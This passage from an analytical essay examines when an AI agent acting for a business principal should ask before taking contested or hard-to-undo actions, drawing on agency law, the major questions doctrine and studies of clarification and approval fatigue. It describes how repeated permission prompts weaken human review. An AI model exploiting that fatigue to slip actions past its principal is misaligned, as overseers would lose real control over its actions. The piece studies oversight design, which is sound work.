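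Inaction can be as contested as action. According to KFF's *Employer Coverage of Travel Costs for Out-of-State Abortion*, a Texas legislator accused Citigroup of violating the state's abortion law shortly after the bank announced that it would cover travel costs for out-of-state abortions. Republicans in Congress also called for financial penalties on companies that paid for such travel. If keeping the benefit and dropping it are both contested, an agent that needs explicit instruction for contested actions may do neither until someone instructs it.

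An agent needs no new authority to keep a benefit that the company has already chosen to offer. But an agent that sets up a new company's first health plan has no earlier choice to preserve, and somebody will object to the plan whether or not it covers abortion.

Constant questions would also make agents much less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the 97% does not prove that users are careless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than a real preference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search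 engine, consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

Fatigue weakens the case for asking because a question prevents a loss only if the principal thinks about it. Suppose p × L is $400 and a question costs $100. If the principal considers only one question in five and approves the rest automatically, a question prevents an expected loss of just $80, so it is no longer worth asking. Each unnecessary question about electric vans could therefore make the principal less likely to think about a later question on health benefits.

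How disruptive a question is also depends on how many others are waiting. Wang and colleagues study several agents that share one person's attention and show that ranking each agent's question separately does not give the best order. A question that seems like a minor interruption to one agent may delay another whose task is more urgent.

Asking more does not reliably produce better results either. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks only when it expects a question to be worth more than acting immediately. On household tasks, with a language model playing the user, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. An agent trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The selective agent also did slightly better than one that always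 asked.

Another of their findings supports having some rule. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions at higher levels of reasoning effort, so a developer can't assume that a model that thinks longer will notice when it should check with the principal.

### How a principal differs from Congress

The comparison with the major questions doctrine breaks down in several places, because Congress is an unusual principal.

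| | Congress | A typical principal of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to answer a question | Often years | Often minutes |
| Who has to agree | Both chambers and the President, or two thirds of each chamber | Usually one person |
| What a failure to answer shows | Very little | Very little, but the agent can ask again |
| What a refusal shows | Little, if a bill died without a vote | A great deal, if it concerned the same action |
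| Whose wishes count | Those of the Congress that passed the law | Those of the principal when the agent acts |

A court needs a presumption about what Congress meant because it cannot ask Congress and wait for an answer, whereas an AI agent can usually ask its principal. Explicit instruction is therefore much easier for an agent to get than for a court, since a minority of senators may block the legislation that would provide it. But being able to ask what its principal wants also makes a special presumption about controversy less necessary for the agent.

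A principal's refusal is also much stronger evidence than a rejected bill. In the earlier example, the failure of an ordinary bill lowered a judge's estimate that a power existed from 50% to 49.6%. Suppose a principal who is willing to allow an action would still refuse it 5% of the time, perhaps by mistake, and an unwilling one would refuse it 95% of the time. A single refusal then lowers an agent's estimate that the principal is willing from 50% to 5%. A second refusal lowers it further, but by less than an independent refusal would, because the principal may be repeating the first answer.

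The timing objection also mostly disappears, because an agent should consider what its principal wants now. The Restatement similarly relies on what the agent reasonably understands "when the agent determines how to act." If people start boycotting a product the day before the agent buys it, the boycott may well change what the principal wants, and the agent can properly take it into account.

Some principals can't answer quickly. A board of eight directors that splits four to four on abortion coverage may, like Congress, give no answer for months. Its failure to agree would then be weak evidence of what it meant by "cut costs by 5%". The agent should probably keep the existing policy and look for savings elsewhere.

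### Narrower rules

A narrower rule could require an agent to ask first only when the principal's own view is unknown and the action is hard to undo. Research gives some support to the second condition. When users could easily correct a mistake afterward, the agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built often concluded that asking first had no advantage. The Singapore Consensus lists tools for overseeing agents, including flagging irreversible actions and reviewing plans before agents carry them out.

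The table compares this rule with the alternatives. The rule on important powers is the one Robe describes in agency law, without the Restatement's principle about known meanings. The last row uses the full cost test, including B.

| Rule | Abortion travel | Doubling the deductible | Vans with a right to cancel | Twice-refused sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction for contested actions | Ask | No question required | Ask | Ask a third time |
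| Explicit instruction for important or dangerous powers | Probably no question | Ask | No question required | Probably no question |
| Ask if the principal's view is unknown and the action is hard to undo | Ask | Ask | Buy and report | Leave it alone |
| Compare the costs of acting, asking and leaving it alone | Ask, unless an equal saving is available | Ask | Buy and report | Leave it alone |

The narrower rule gives sensible results in all four cases without requiring the agent to measure public controversy. Dropping the travel benefit counts as hard to undo because an employee might need it before management restores it, and so does a new deductible because it would normally last a whole plan year. But the rule works only if the principal notices mistakes, so the agent must report what it did. The rule would also let an agent cancel the shop owner's monthly donation, since the owner can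 restart it, even if the cancellation causes an embarrassing story first. The full cost test handles that case better, but it requires the agent to estimate more quantities, which it can get wrong.

Principals could also write their own lists, such as "ask me about anything to do with abortion, guns or elections". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares user-written rules with per-action approval and automated review. With such a list, the agent would rely on the principal's judgment instead of guessing what the public finds controversial, but it would still need a default for subjects the principal did not foresee.

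For the benefits cut, the agent could present one plan instead of asking a series of questions. The plan would list the proposed savings, keep the travel benefit for now and mention that the company could drop it. Anthropic's figures suggest that people examine plans more critically than single requests. A developer worried about one model making the same choice for thousands of companies could set a default for contested subjects on which a principal has already taken a position. The agent would keep the existing choice and mention the alternative in its plan.
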